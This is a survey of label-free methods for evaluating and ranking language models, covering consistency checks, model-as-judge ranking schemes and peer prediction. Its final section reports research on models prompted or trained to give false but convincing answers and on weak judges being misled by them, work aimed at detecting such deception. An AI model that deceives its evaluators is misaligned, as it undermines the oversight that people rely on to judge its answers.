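In 2023 two research teams proposed using such checks to evaluate language models. *Bring Your Own Data!* (Jain, Saifullah and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a model's output changes when its input text is edited. Some edits should change the output (sensitivity) and others should not (invariance). For instance, a customer-service model should not start swearing because a customer does.

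Their test of knowledge used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They inserted "not" after the first "is", "was" or "were", so that "April is the fourth month" became "April is not the fourth month". If a model has learned the fact, the second sentence should have a higher log-perplexity, a measure that is low when the model assigns high probability to each successive piece of text. They averaged the increase over all the sentences, and this score closely tracked accuracy on the labelled trivia test TriviaQA.

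Two models did not fit the pattern. Cohere's command model scored lower than its TriviaQA accuracy would suggest, and it often ignored negation. It answered "Fish" both when asked what type of creature a sterlet is and when asked what type it is not. OpenAI's small text-ada-001 changed its answer almost every time a "not" was added, which gave it a high score despite poor accuracy. Jain and colleagues see this as a weakness of TriviaQA, whose simple questions don't test grammar. It also means their score mixes knowledge with sensitivity to the word "not".

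The score also depends on people, because it relies on the original sentences being true. That assumption is reasonable for Wikipedia, whose editors check them, but not for fan fiction, as the paper acknowledges. Language models commonly train on Wikipedia, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the exact sentences.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models whose decisions people cannot grade. Chess engines play far better than any person, but even a beginner knows that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning if castling is impossible. The team generated 200,000 such positions and had the engine Leela Chess Zero evaluate each one in several orientations, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.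 Large contradictions were rare, but a deliberate search found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

The language models the researchers tested were much less consistent. When GPT-3.5 forecast an event and its negation, the two probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 52.6% of cases. For GPT-4, this happened in 10.9% of cases. In 78 of 1,560 tests on bail decisions, GPT-3.5 refused a suspect bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

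Improving one kind of consistency did not improve the others. When the team told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, large violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

These forecasting tests could not show whether the more consistent model was also more accurate, because the events had not happened yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore used events that happened after the models' training data ended but before the test. It measured each contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. It compared these amounts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as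 0 or 1. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Measure | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

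The combined checks predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than MMLU did, but the choice of check matters a great deal. On news questions, models that did better on the negation check were, if anything, less accurate. One reason may be that a model can pass some checks without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the conditional probability check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, because its answers give 25% for the product and 50% for both.

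The evidence comes from a small set of forecasters, and the analysis left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its own answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had adjusted for, but not reliably more accurate.

### ReasonerRank and the Consistent and Inconsistent ratio

Two methods from 2025 use "consistency" more loosely. Both rely at least partly on agreement between different models, and neither tests whether a model contradicts itself when a question changes.

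*ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) prompts each model for an answer, three steps of reasoning, supporting evidence and a conclusion. It deducts points for missing parts and uses embeddings to measure how similar each step is to the next and to the evidence. The highest-scoring models then vote on each question, and the final ranking depends on how often each model agrees with the winning answer.

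The team tested ReasonerRank on MMLU, reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured how much the top one, top two, top three and so on of the estimated ranking overlapped with the top group of the same size in the true ranking, and averaged the results. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of 14 models scores about 0.54. The team did not report correlations with accuracy.

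| Test | Models | ReasonerRank | Majority vote of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 14 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The reasoning scores contribute little to this result. Without the vote, the overlap on MMLU was only 0.47, which is worse than a random order. This is less surprising because the similarity score would give a model full marks for coherence between its steps if it wrote the same sentence three times. ReasonerRank's advantage over a simple majority vote is also fragile. The majority vote did better on MMLU when there were 11 or 12 models, and with 16 models ReasonerRank beat it for only four of the 15 panel sizes tested. A tester without labels would not know which panel size to choose.

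The Consistent and Inconsistent ratio is a way to evaluate models that sort texts into categories. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) paired each large model with a small one that had human labels for 5% of the texts. The small model gives every other text the category of the labelled examples it most resembles. The large model categorises each text twice, first alone and then after being given the small model's answer. A text is consistent if all three answers match, and the ratio is the number of consistent texts divided by the number of inconsistent ones. The method still needs human labels, but only for a small share of the texts.

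On ten datasets, including banking queries and Reddit posts, the correlation between this ratio and accuracy was 0.93 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4o Mini, 0.81 for Llama-8B and 0.72 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each correlation was calculated for one model across datasets, so these results show that the ratio can identify the tasks a model does well, but not that it can rank models. Gemini had the highest ratio on all ten datasets but was the most accurate on only six, so choosing the model with the highest ratio did no better than always choosing Gemini. In the worst case, Gemini was nearly eight points less accurate than GPT-3.5.

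### What repetition adds

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The exam is an annotated benchmark, but its results help show what a label-free check would catch. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related variants, and each model answered every question six times.

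The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to be right on four tries at all four variants in a family, 16 answers in total, the average fell to 86%. Random mistakes would have caused a much larger drop. Gemini 4 Neon was right on 96.8% of single tries, so if its mistakes were random, it would have given 16 correct answers in only 59% of families. It did so in 85.8% because its mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

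Repeating a question is not enough to reliably expose such mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, gave wrong answers 2.2% of the time, but in four tries it would give a mix of right and wrong answers on only about 0.4% of questions. On most of the questions it got wrong, it was wrong every time. A tester without labels would notice these errors only if the wrong answers differed from one another.

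Variants revealed more. GPT-6.2 Astra gave fewer than 16 correct answers in 7.6% of families, but in each of those it still answered at least one of the related questions correctly. To find these failures without labels, a tester would have to know how the answers to the variants are related, and the correct answer can differ between variants in this exam. The questions are also elementary, so a model is unlikely to hold a false belief that affects a whole family.

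Even so, ranking the 18 models by stability, meaning how rarely they mixed right and wrong answers to the same question, gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97. As in the eye-chart study, the wide range of accuracies, here from 69% to 98%, raises the correlation. The two rankings agreed less closely among models with similar accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, was sixth by stability but ninth by accuracy. The test also used questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the correlation may not hold for ordinary questions.

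### Where the method is useful

Consistency checks let a tester reject unreliable models without an expert. A model that contradicts itself on 30% of valid yes-or-no pairs cannot be more than 85% accurate on them. The checks can also show which answers a person should review first. On CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, GPT-4o Mini was right on 97% of the texts that Chen and colleagues counted as consistent and on 43% of the others.

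The same checks can reveal that a model has changed after deployment. Jain and colleagues suggest running them on the text that a live system receives. Chen and colleagues list tracking quality over time as an advantage of their ratio but did not test this. A simple version would be to ask the model the same 1,000 pairs of questions every week. A rise in the violation rate from 5% to 8% would be too large to attribute to chance, and since the questions stayed the same, the cause would have to be the model or the system around it. With live text, the rate could also rise because users had started asking harder questions. A steady violation rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update could replace correct answers with wrong ones that are just as consistent.

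Consistency tests miss stable errors, which is a serious problem when ranking models. Suppose one model gets a random 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong each time, and another always gets the same 10% wrong, however the tester words them. The first contradicts itself on 9.5% of paraphrased pairs and the second on none, so a ranking by consistency puts the less accurate model first. A developer who trains a model on its own consistency may only make its wrong answers more stable.

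## Models that judge and rank one another

Neither consistency checks nor counts of matching answers can show which of two essays is better, so a tester may use a language model as a judge. If the models in a pool judge one another, their verdicts can be combined into a ranking without any outside authority. Poor judges make such a ranking unreliable, so most designs of this kind try to estimate, without labels, which judges should be given more weight.

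### How a judge compares two answers

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question, two answers and instructions on what to look for, and replies with A, B or a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 990 for 45 models. Grading one answer at a time, for instance out of ten, requires fewer judgments but can miss small differences.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested how often model judges agree with people. Six models answered MT-Bench's 80 questions, then GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often-repeated claim that judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from this study. With ties included, the figures fall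 to 66% and 63%, and random verdicts would agree 33% of the time.

Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were, ranging from about 70% when their win rates were similar to close to 100% when one was far better. Newer judges still have this difficulty. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, a 2026 comparison of judge prompts and models, found that judges were right about 97% of the time when classifying answers by accuracy, but only 60% to 70% of the time on ambiguous items. Judges are therefore least reliable for ranking the leading models, which are close in quality.

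### Position and length bias

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. This was a hard test, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart.

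The team also tested whether judges favour length. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made each answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. These judges date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. Randomising the order requires only one judgment per comparison, and the bias evens out over many comparisons. Showing GPT-4 three examples of good verdicts raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% but quadrupled the cost. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids position bias by having the judge score each answer in a separate prompt.

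Length bias is harder to remove. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, averaged the scores of four judges. GPT-3.5-turbo's scores fell with answer length (a correlation of −0.18) and those of the small model SmolLM2 rose (+0.23), while the panel's average was almost unrelated to length (+0.01). Averaging worked because the biases happened to be opposite. It would not remove the bias from a panel of judges that all favor long answers.

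### From comparisons to a ranking

The simplest ranking orders models by their share of wins, but this is unfair if some models faced stronger opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for the opposition. It gives each model i a score sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

The odds that i beats j are e^(sᵢ − sⱼ), so they depend only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, i has a 50% probability of beating j.

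Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with model B, and B wins 60 of 100 with model C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so their scores differ by 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. B's odds against C are 1.5 to 1, a difference of 0.41. If B's score is 0, A's is 1.10 and C's is −0.41. These scores predict that A would beat C with odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, although no judge has compared them. When judges have compared every pair, the results rarely match any one set of scores exactly, so a computer finds the scores that make all the observed results most likely.

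The model assumes that quality lies on a single scale, so it cannot represent a case where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also treats every judge's verdict as equally informative.

### Triplets: finding the worst of three

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) starts from groups of three models, in which each model judges the other two and picks the worse one. The two better models should agree on which model is worst, just as an expert and a reasonably knowledgeable person should both be able to identify a novice.

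The method takes a pool of models and their answers to unlabelled prompts. The full version examines every possible trio of models, which means 9,880 trios for a pool of 40. All models start with the same reputation. After each round, a model's new reputation is the share of rivals it beats in a weighted vote, and its own votes in the next round count in proportion to that reputation. This repeats until the reputations settle, and the models are then ranked by reputation. A faster version repeatedly replaces the worst of three models with another from the pool.

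Dhurandhar and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees success. Let the three accuracies be a₁ > a₂ > a₃, and let m be the largest share of questions on which any two models give the same wrong answer. The better two must both be right on at least a₁ + a₂ − 1 of the questions, while the worst can match either of them on at most a₃ + m. The vote is therefore certain to identify the worst model if

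a₃ < a₁ + a₂ − 1 − m.

If the better two models have accuracies of 90% and 80% and m is 5%, the third model's accuracy must be below 65% to meet the condition. Three models at 95%, 94% and 93% don't meet it, even if they never share an error. The method can still succeed when the condition isn't met, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The main test used 40 models' summaries of 3,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each "judge" favoured whichever summary shared more pairs of adjacent words with its own, rather than giving an opinion, so the method measured agreement. The reference ranking used the same word-pair measure to compare the models' summaries with the datasets' reference summaries. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, the full method scored about 0.88 on both datasets. Comparing each model with the most common word pairs in the pool scored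 about 0.80. Since the same measure produced both the estimated and reference rankings, the result doesn't show that people would rank the summaries this way.

In a small test against human preferences, three people chose the best of four models' replies to 100 prompts about moral questions. The triplet method found the best and worst models but swapped the middle two. In simulated multiple-choice tests, the method did very badly when there were few possible answers. A weak model that wrongly answers "no" will favour another that also answers "no", so weak models raise one another's rankings.

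### PiCO: learning which reviewers to trust

*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts academic peer review to language models. Every model answers the same unlabelled questions, and randomly chosen models compare pairs of anonymous answers. Each reviewing model has a weight between 0 and 1, and a model's score is the total weight of the verdicts in its favour.

PiCO learns each reviewer's weight from its consistency assumption, that models whose answers score well also judge well. It searches for the weights that correlate most strongly with the scores they produce. It also removes the lowest-scoring reviewers one at a time until 60% are gone, but still ranks the removed models.

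The pool contained 15 models from 2023, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B. The references were three rankings based on human preferences. To test the assumption, the team also set the weights by hand according to the human ranking. The table gives the rank correlation between each result and the human ranking.

| Reviewers' weights | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
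| Weakest models count most | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All count equally | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Strongest models count most | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Learned by PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

This result only weakly supports the assumption, though Ning and colleagues take it as confirmation. Giving stronger models more weight improved the correlation by only 0.01 or 0.02 over equal weights. PiCO's learned weights did much better than weights that followed the true order, so its advantage must come from something else, probably ignoring the worst reviewers altogether. A single outside judge, Claude 3, did about as well as PiCO on Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.90, though worse on the other two.

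The search for consistent weights is circular too. Suppose six of ten models write in bullet points and prefer answers in bullet points. If those six get full weight and the other four get almost none, the six will also get high scores, so the weights and scores will agree almost perfectly. PiCO would accept this solution whether or not the bullet points made the answers better.

### Estimating each judge's power to discriminate

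Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do not assume that good answerers judge well. They extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge k a discrimination value γₖ:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

With the earlier gap of 1.10 between A and B, a judge with a γ of 1 prefers A 75% of the time, one with a γ of 2 does so 90% of the time, and one with a γ of 0 does so half the time. The method uses only the verdicts to estimate the models' scores and the judges' γ values together, with a margin of error for each. Judges whose verdicts fit a common ranking receive high γ values, and their verdicts count for more. The judges need not be among the models they rank.

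On Chatbot Arena, ten judges compared the answers of 20 chatbots from 2023. When the judges were weighted, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. The weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where the team thinks it belonged. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so the data could not show which was better.

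The team's own dataset is more recent, with 45 models, 18 judges and 36,000 comparisons, but it has no human ranking for reference. In a further test with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92, measured against the ranking that the same weighted method produced from all the data. The test therefore shows that weighting helps approximate that full ranking from less data, but not whether the full ranking is right.

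### How more data can make a ranking more confidently wrong

Xu and colleagues warn that treating unequal judges as equal can make a ranking "more confidently wrong" as data accumulate. Extra comparisons shrink the margin of error but do not remove the bias caused by assuming the judges are equal.

Suppose a good judge, with a γ of 1, would prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1 and B to C with odds of 3 to 1, so A is the best of the three. The good judge compares only B with C, and prefers B 75% of the time. A weak judge, with a γ of 0.25, compares A with C. Its odds are 9 to the power of 0.25, or about 1.7 to 1, so it prefers A only 63% of the time. A tester who treats the judges as equal concludes that B is better than A. With 100 comparisons per pair, B's apparent lead is slightly under two standard errors, so a careful tester would hesitate. With 10,000 per pair, the lead is about 18 standard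 errors, and even a careful tester would be confident in the wrong order.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating judges whose abilities they knew. When they ignored the differences between judges, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and even less often as they added data. With the judge-aware model, the share of intervals that contained the true scores remained close to 95%.

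The order of the models is less fragile than the scores those intervals describe. If every pair of models gets the same mix of judges, ignoring the differences between judges distorts the gaps between scores, but the order still comes out right with enough data. The order can be wrong when some models get weaker judges than others, which can easily happen if a tester adds models and changes judges over time.

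The team proves that its method is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true values as the number of comparisons grows. The proof has several requirements:

- The tester assigns comparisons at random, and every judge has some chance of seeing every pair of models. In the example above, the weak judge saw only one pair, so no calculation could tell a weak judge from a small difference in quality.
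- At least two models differ in quality, since otherwise nothing distinguishes a good judge from a bad one.
- The formula is correct, with one γ per judge for every kind of question. An extra analysis of the team's own data suggests that this is only roughly true, because judges' ability to discriminate changed with the length of the question.
- Once the scores and γ values are fixed, the judges' errors are independent.
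- Every γ is positive. As with agreement rates, the data alone cannot rule out the mirror image, in which all the judges prefer worse answers.

The warning also applies to the judge-aware method, because it requires independence. If most judges favor long answers, a ranking by length may fit their verdicts best, and the judges that favor length most then receive the highest γ values. More data would also make that ranking look more certain. Xu and colleagues state that γ measures how sharply a judge follows the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct, and they leave shared biases to future work.

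### CoEval: models that also write the questions

CoEval can create a test without existing questions, from a description as short as one line. A model acting as the teacher chooses which features to vary across the questions, writes a scoring guide and then writes the questions. For a test on drug interactions, the features included the severity of the interaction and whether the patient was pregnant. Other models answer as students, and a panel of judges from different companies scores each answer from 0 to 1. CoEval can exclude judges from the student's own company to guard against self-preference.

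In the weighted version, a judge's weight depends on how closely its scores agree with the rest of the panel's. A question's weight depends on how widely the models' scores on it vary, so a question that every model answers equally well hardly counts. Each model receives a weighted average score. The question weights help with saturation, although a badly written question can also make scores vary and so gain weight.

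The best-known result, a correlation of 0.86 with ground truth, came from 191 questions in two public science tests, SciQ and ARC-Challenge, rather than from questions CoEval had written. Three older models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.2-3B, answered the test questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 573 answers, and Apartsin and Aperstein compared the accuracy scores with the official answers. The three judges gave identical verdicts, so any one of them would have reached 0.86 alone. Because the questions are public, the judges may have seen the answers in training.

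Results on other material varied widely. On summaries, where the reference was an automatic measure of similarity to a model summary, a panel of four cheaper judges reached only 0.23, and a single GPT-4o judge reached 0.26. When 13 models were ranked on science and reasoning questions with known answers, the weighted version had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for a plain average.

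CoEval is meant to rank models in fields without labels, but the evidence that it works is weakest in those fields. It ranked three models on drug interactions, clinical reasoning and legal analysis, using 40 questions it generated for each field, but none of the fields had a reference ranking to compare with the results. One sample question on drug interactions describes a pregnant woman who is taking oral contraceptives. A clinician would probably have questioned this, but the process has no step for clinicians to review the questions.

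The judge weights protect against some bad judges. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six random-scoring judges to a panel of four, the weighted result hardly changed. But when a panel had four good judges and five bad ones that shared the same error, the bad judges received all the weight and the ranking was reversed.

### Are good answerers good judges?

PiCO directly assumes that models that answer better also judge better, and the triplet method relies on the same assumption when it gives more votes to models with higher reputations. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Before You Judge*, using 11 judges on 21 tasks. Each judge answered the questions itself and separately decided whether weaker models' answers were correct. Across models, better answerers were usually better judges. On individual questions, however, a judge's ability to answer correctly was only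 weakly related to whether it judged another model's answer correctly.

One reason is that judges approve too many answers. On average, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A judge that accepts nearly every answer will usually be right when the answer is correct, whether or not it knows the subject. The answer being judged can also mislead the judge. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, including on a problem it could solve on its own.

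Having the judge answer first and use its own answer as a reference helped in both studies. GPT-4's mistakes fell from 14 to 3 out of 20, and Lin and colleagues found that the correlation between answering and judging rose by 0.35 on average. But this makes the assumption true partly by design, because the judge is checking whether other models agree with it. If its own answer is wrong, it tends to reject correct answers and accept ones that repeat its mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for this reason, judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

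The strongest evidence for the assumption is more recent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared 12 models' positions on a general leaderboard, which included no judging tasks, with their accuracy as judges on three benchmarks. The correlation was 0.96, or 0.89 after excluding three models whose leaderboard versions differed from the versions tested. Many of the models were "System-1" decision models, named after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking, so the result may not apply to judges that reason at length.

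In the data that Xu and colleagues published, 14 models appear both in the 45-model ranking and among the judges. For these models, the rank correlation between answering and discrimination (γ) is about 0.6. Llama-3.3-70B ranked 30th as an answerer but tied for third among 20 judges on one dataset, with a γ of 2.22. GLM-4.5-Air ranked 22nd and had a γ of only 0.12. This is indirect evidence about accuracy because discrimination measures how well a judge fits the panel's ranking.

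A tester cannot identify the exceptions by checking whether a judge gives the same answer the same score each time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small model LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score on all three tries for 97% of answers, but its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.03 on mathematics and 0.16 on writing.

The assumption therefore holds well enough to justify removing very weak models from a panel, which probably gave PiCO its largest gain, but it is a poor basis for weighting several good judges against one another. None of the four ranking designs has been shown to rank the leading models of 2026, whose answers are closer in quality than those of the older models in these tests.

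## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

A judge has to decide which answer is better, and a strong model may be able to mislead the judge. Peer prediction replaces this decision with a score for how well an answer helps to predict what other models answered to the same question. The tester can check the prediction against those models' answers without knowing which of them is right.

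### Paying people for reports that nobody can verify

Economists designed the method for people. A website that pays customers for reviews can't check whether a reviewer really disliked a product, so it can only compare her review with other people's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows that paying reviewers for agreeing with each other encourages them to lie.

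In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time, so they like 65% of products overall. A customer who disliked the product should lower her estimate of the chance that the next customer will like it, but only to 54%. If she is paid for matching the next review, she earns more on average by claiming she liked the product.

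Miller and colleagues instead have the website turn her review into a forecast of the next one, and pay her for the accuracy of that forecast. If she reports that she disliked the product, the website forecasts a 54% chance that the next customer will like it. If she reports that she liked it, the forecast is 71%. Her payment depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the review that actually followed. Since the true chance is 54%, honesty earns her −0.69 on average and lying earns −0.75. (The website can add a constant so that nobody owes money.)

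Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. But there can be other equilibria, and *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted economic theory, notes that uninformative ones can give scores at least as high. In this example, if all customers claim to like every product, each scores −0.34 per review, which is higher than the score of about −0.63 when everyone is honest.

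Whoever runs the website also needs to know in advance how common good products are and how customers react to them. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, also from 2004, avoids this requirement by having respondents predict how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the respondents predicted. Suppose 65% of people give a wrong answer and 35% the right one, but their average predictions were 75% and 25%. The right answer earns ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34 and the wrong one earns ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14, although more people gave it. This can happen when the people who know the truth also know that the mistake is common.

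### Source, target and expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. All the models under test answer the same question, and the method then compares them in pairs. It scores one model (the source) by how well its answer helps a separate model (the expert) predict the other model's answer (the target's). The expert can be much weaker than both.

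The expert first sees three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, which show how the two models tend to respond. It then sees the new question and the source's answer. Instead of letting the expert write a reply, the software feeds it the target's actual answer and records how probable the expert considered that text. It repeats this without any of the source's answers. The source's score is

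log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Each model's final score is its average score over all targets and experts. The tester needs access to the experts' probabilities but not to those of the tested models.

Suppose the target chose B on a multiple-choice question, and the expert gave B a probability of 30% before seeing the source's answer.

| Source's answer | Expert's new probability for B | Source's score |
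|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 |
| "It could be any of them" | 30% | ln(0.30/0.30) = 0 |
| C | 20% | ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.41 |

Agreement between the source and target answers usually helps, but it isn't necessary for a positive score. If the source chose C on the earlier questions whenever the target chose B, the expert could learn the pattern, and C would earn a positive score. A full written answer that explains a common mistake could also help the expert predict the answers of models that made it.

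### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all the models and experts share a prior, meaning that they assign the same probability in advance to every combination of answers. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score. This solves the problem in the customer example, because if every model always gives the same answer, the expert already expects it and every model scores zero.

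The mirror-image problem remains, however, because models that all swapped "yes" and "no" would earn the same scores if the expert knew about the swap. "Honest" also means only that a model reports what it believes, so a model with false beliefs can still be honest.

The theorem applies to models that choose their answers to maximise the score, for example because a developer trained them on it. It does not show that the score ranks existing models by accuracy. When there are only two models, the theorem's assumptions imply that a perfect expert would give both the same score on every question. This is because the score measures how much more often two answers occur together than they would by chance, which is the same whichever model is the source.

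A shared prior is also unrealistic, because language models differ in their training data. Witkowski and Parkes's *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* calls the assumption a significant obstacle to using Miller and colleagues' method. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem lets priors differ if the models and experts come from the same varied population. It assumes limits on how much one model's answer can change the probability of another's, and on how far two members of the population can disagree about the probability of an answer. With enough models and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. A model that lies while the others are honest can gain only a little, because a lie that fools one expert is unlikely to fool a large and varied group.

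The theorem's guarantee requires very large numbers of models and experts. Suppose that both limits correspond to a factor of about 2.7, that there are four possible answers, and that the tester wants 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1. The formula then requires about 1,470 of each. For free text of up to 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.5 million of each. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The main experiments used three or four models and often a single expert.

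### Experiments with honest and deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains from existing benchmarks, including MMLU, and rewrote them so that models had to answer in free text. They used the benchmarks' labels only to check the results.

The test of resistance to deception used copies of the same model, some instructed to answer informatively and others to give false but convincing answers. The answering models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. For comparison, the experts also acted as ordinary judges and scored each answer from 1 to 10. As judges, they did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still distinguished honest from deceptive answers when the answering models were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

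Peer prediction generally worked better as this gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer has little effect on its prediction. A weak expert depends on the source, so an honest answer improves its prediction a lot and a deceptive one makes it much worse.

The pattern is uneven, however. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions. The honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 77% with 1.5 billion, 44% with 3 billion, and 74% with 7 billion. The theorem can't explain these results, because a perfect expert would have produced a tie between two models. They must come from ways that real experts and the actual procedure differ from the theorem's assumptions.

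Most of the deception came from prompts, and models that learn to deceive during training may do so more subtly. Qiu and colleagues ran one test with such a model, a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people. The weaker experts again did better, which is encouraging, but a result from one such model is limited evidence.

The peer prediction score also worked as a training signal. The team first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, and worked better than training on scores from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

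### Whether higher scores mean better answers

Detecting models that lie is easier than ranking models that are all trying to answer correctly. For this harder task, Qiu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter expert to compare Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger models tended to score higher. The team used size as a proxy for quality, alongside accuracy, because the score also reflects a model's reasoning. But larger models may also score higher because they write more detailed answers, which give the expert more information.

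The scores had a correlation of 0.50 with actual accuracy across models and domains. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These figures mix differences between models with differences between subjects, so they don't show how often the method ranks two models correctly.

The results for individual answers are weaker and depend heavily on the expert. A separate test with four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters measured the correlation between each answer's score and whether it was correct.

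| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The low correlations are only partly due to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label, the explanation Qiu and colleagues give. If bell-shaped scores separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers perfectly, the correlation would still be about 0.8, and the type of label can't make it negative. With the 7-billion expert, wrong answers really did tend to score higher than right ones.

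A tester therefore has to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of labelled tasks and keeping the best, so the method still needs some labels in practice. An expert that works on labelled mathematics questions may still fail on unlabelled legal ones.

The scores also depend on which other models are in the pool, so they can support a ranking but can't show how often a model is wrong.

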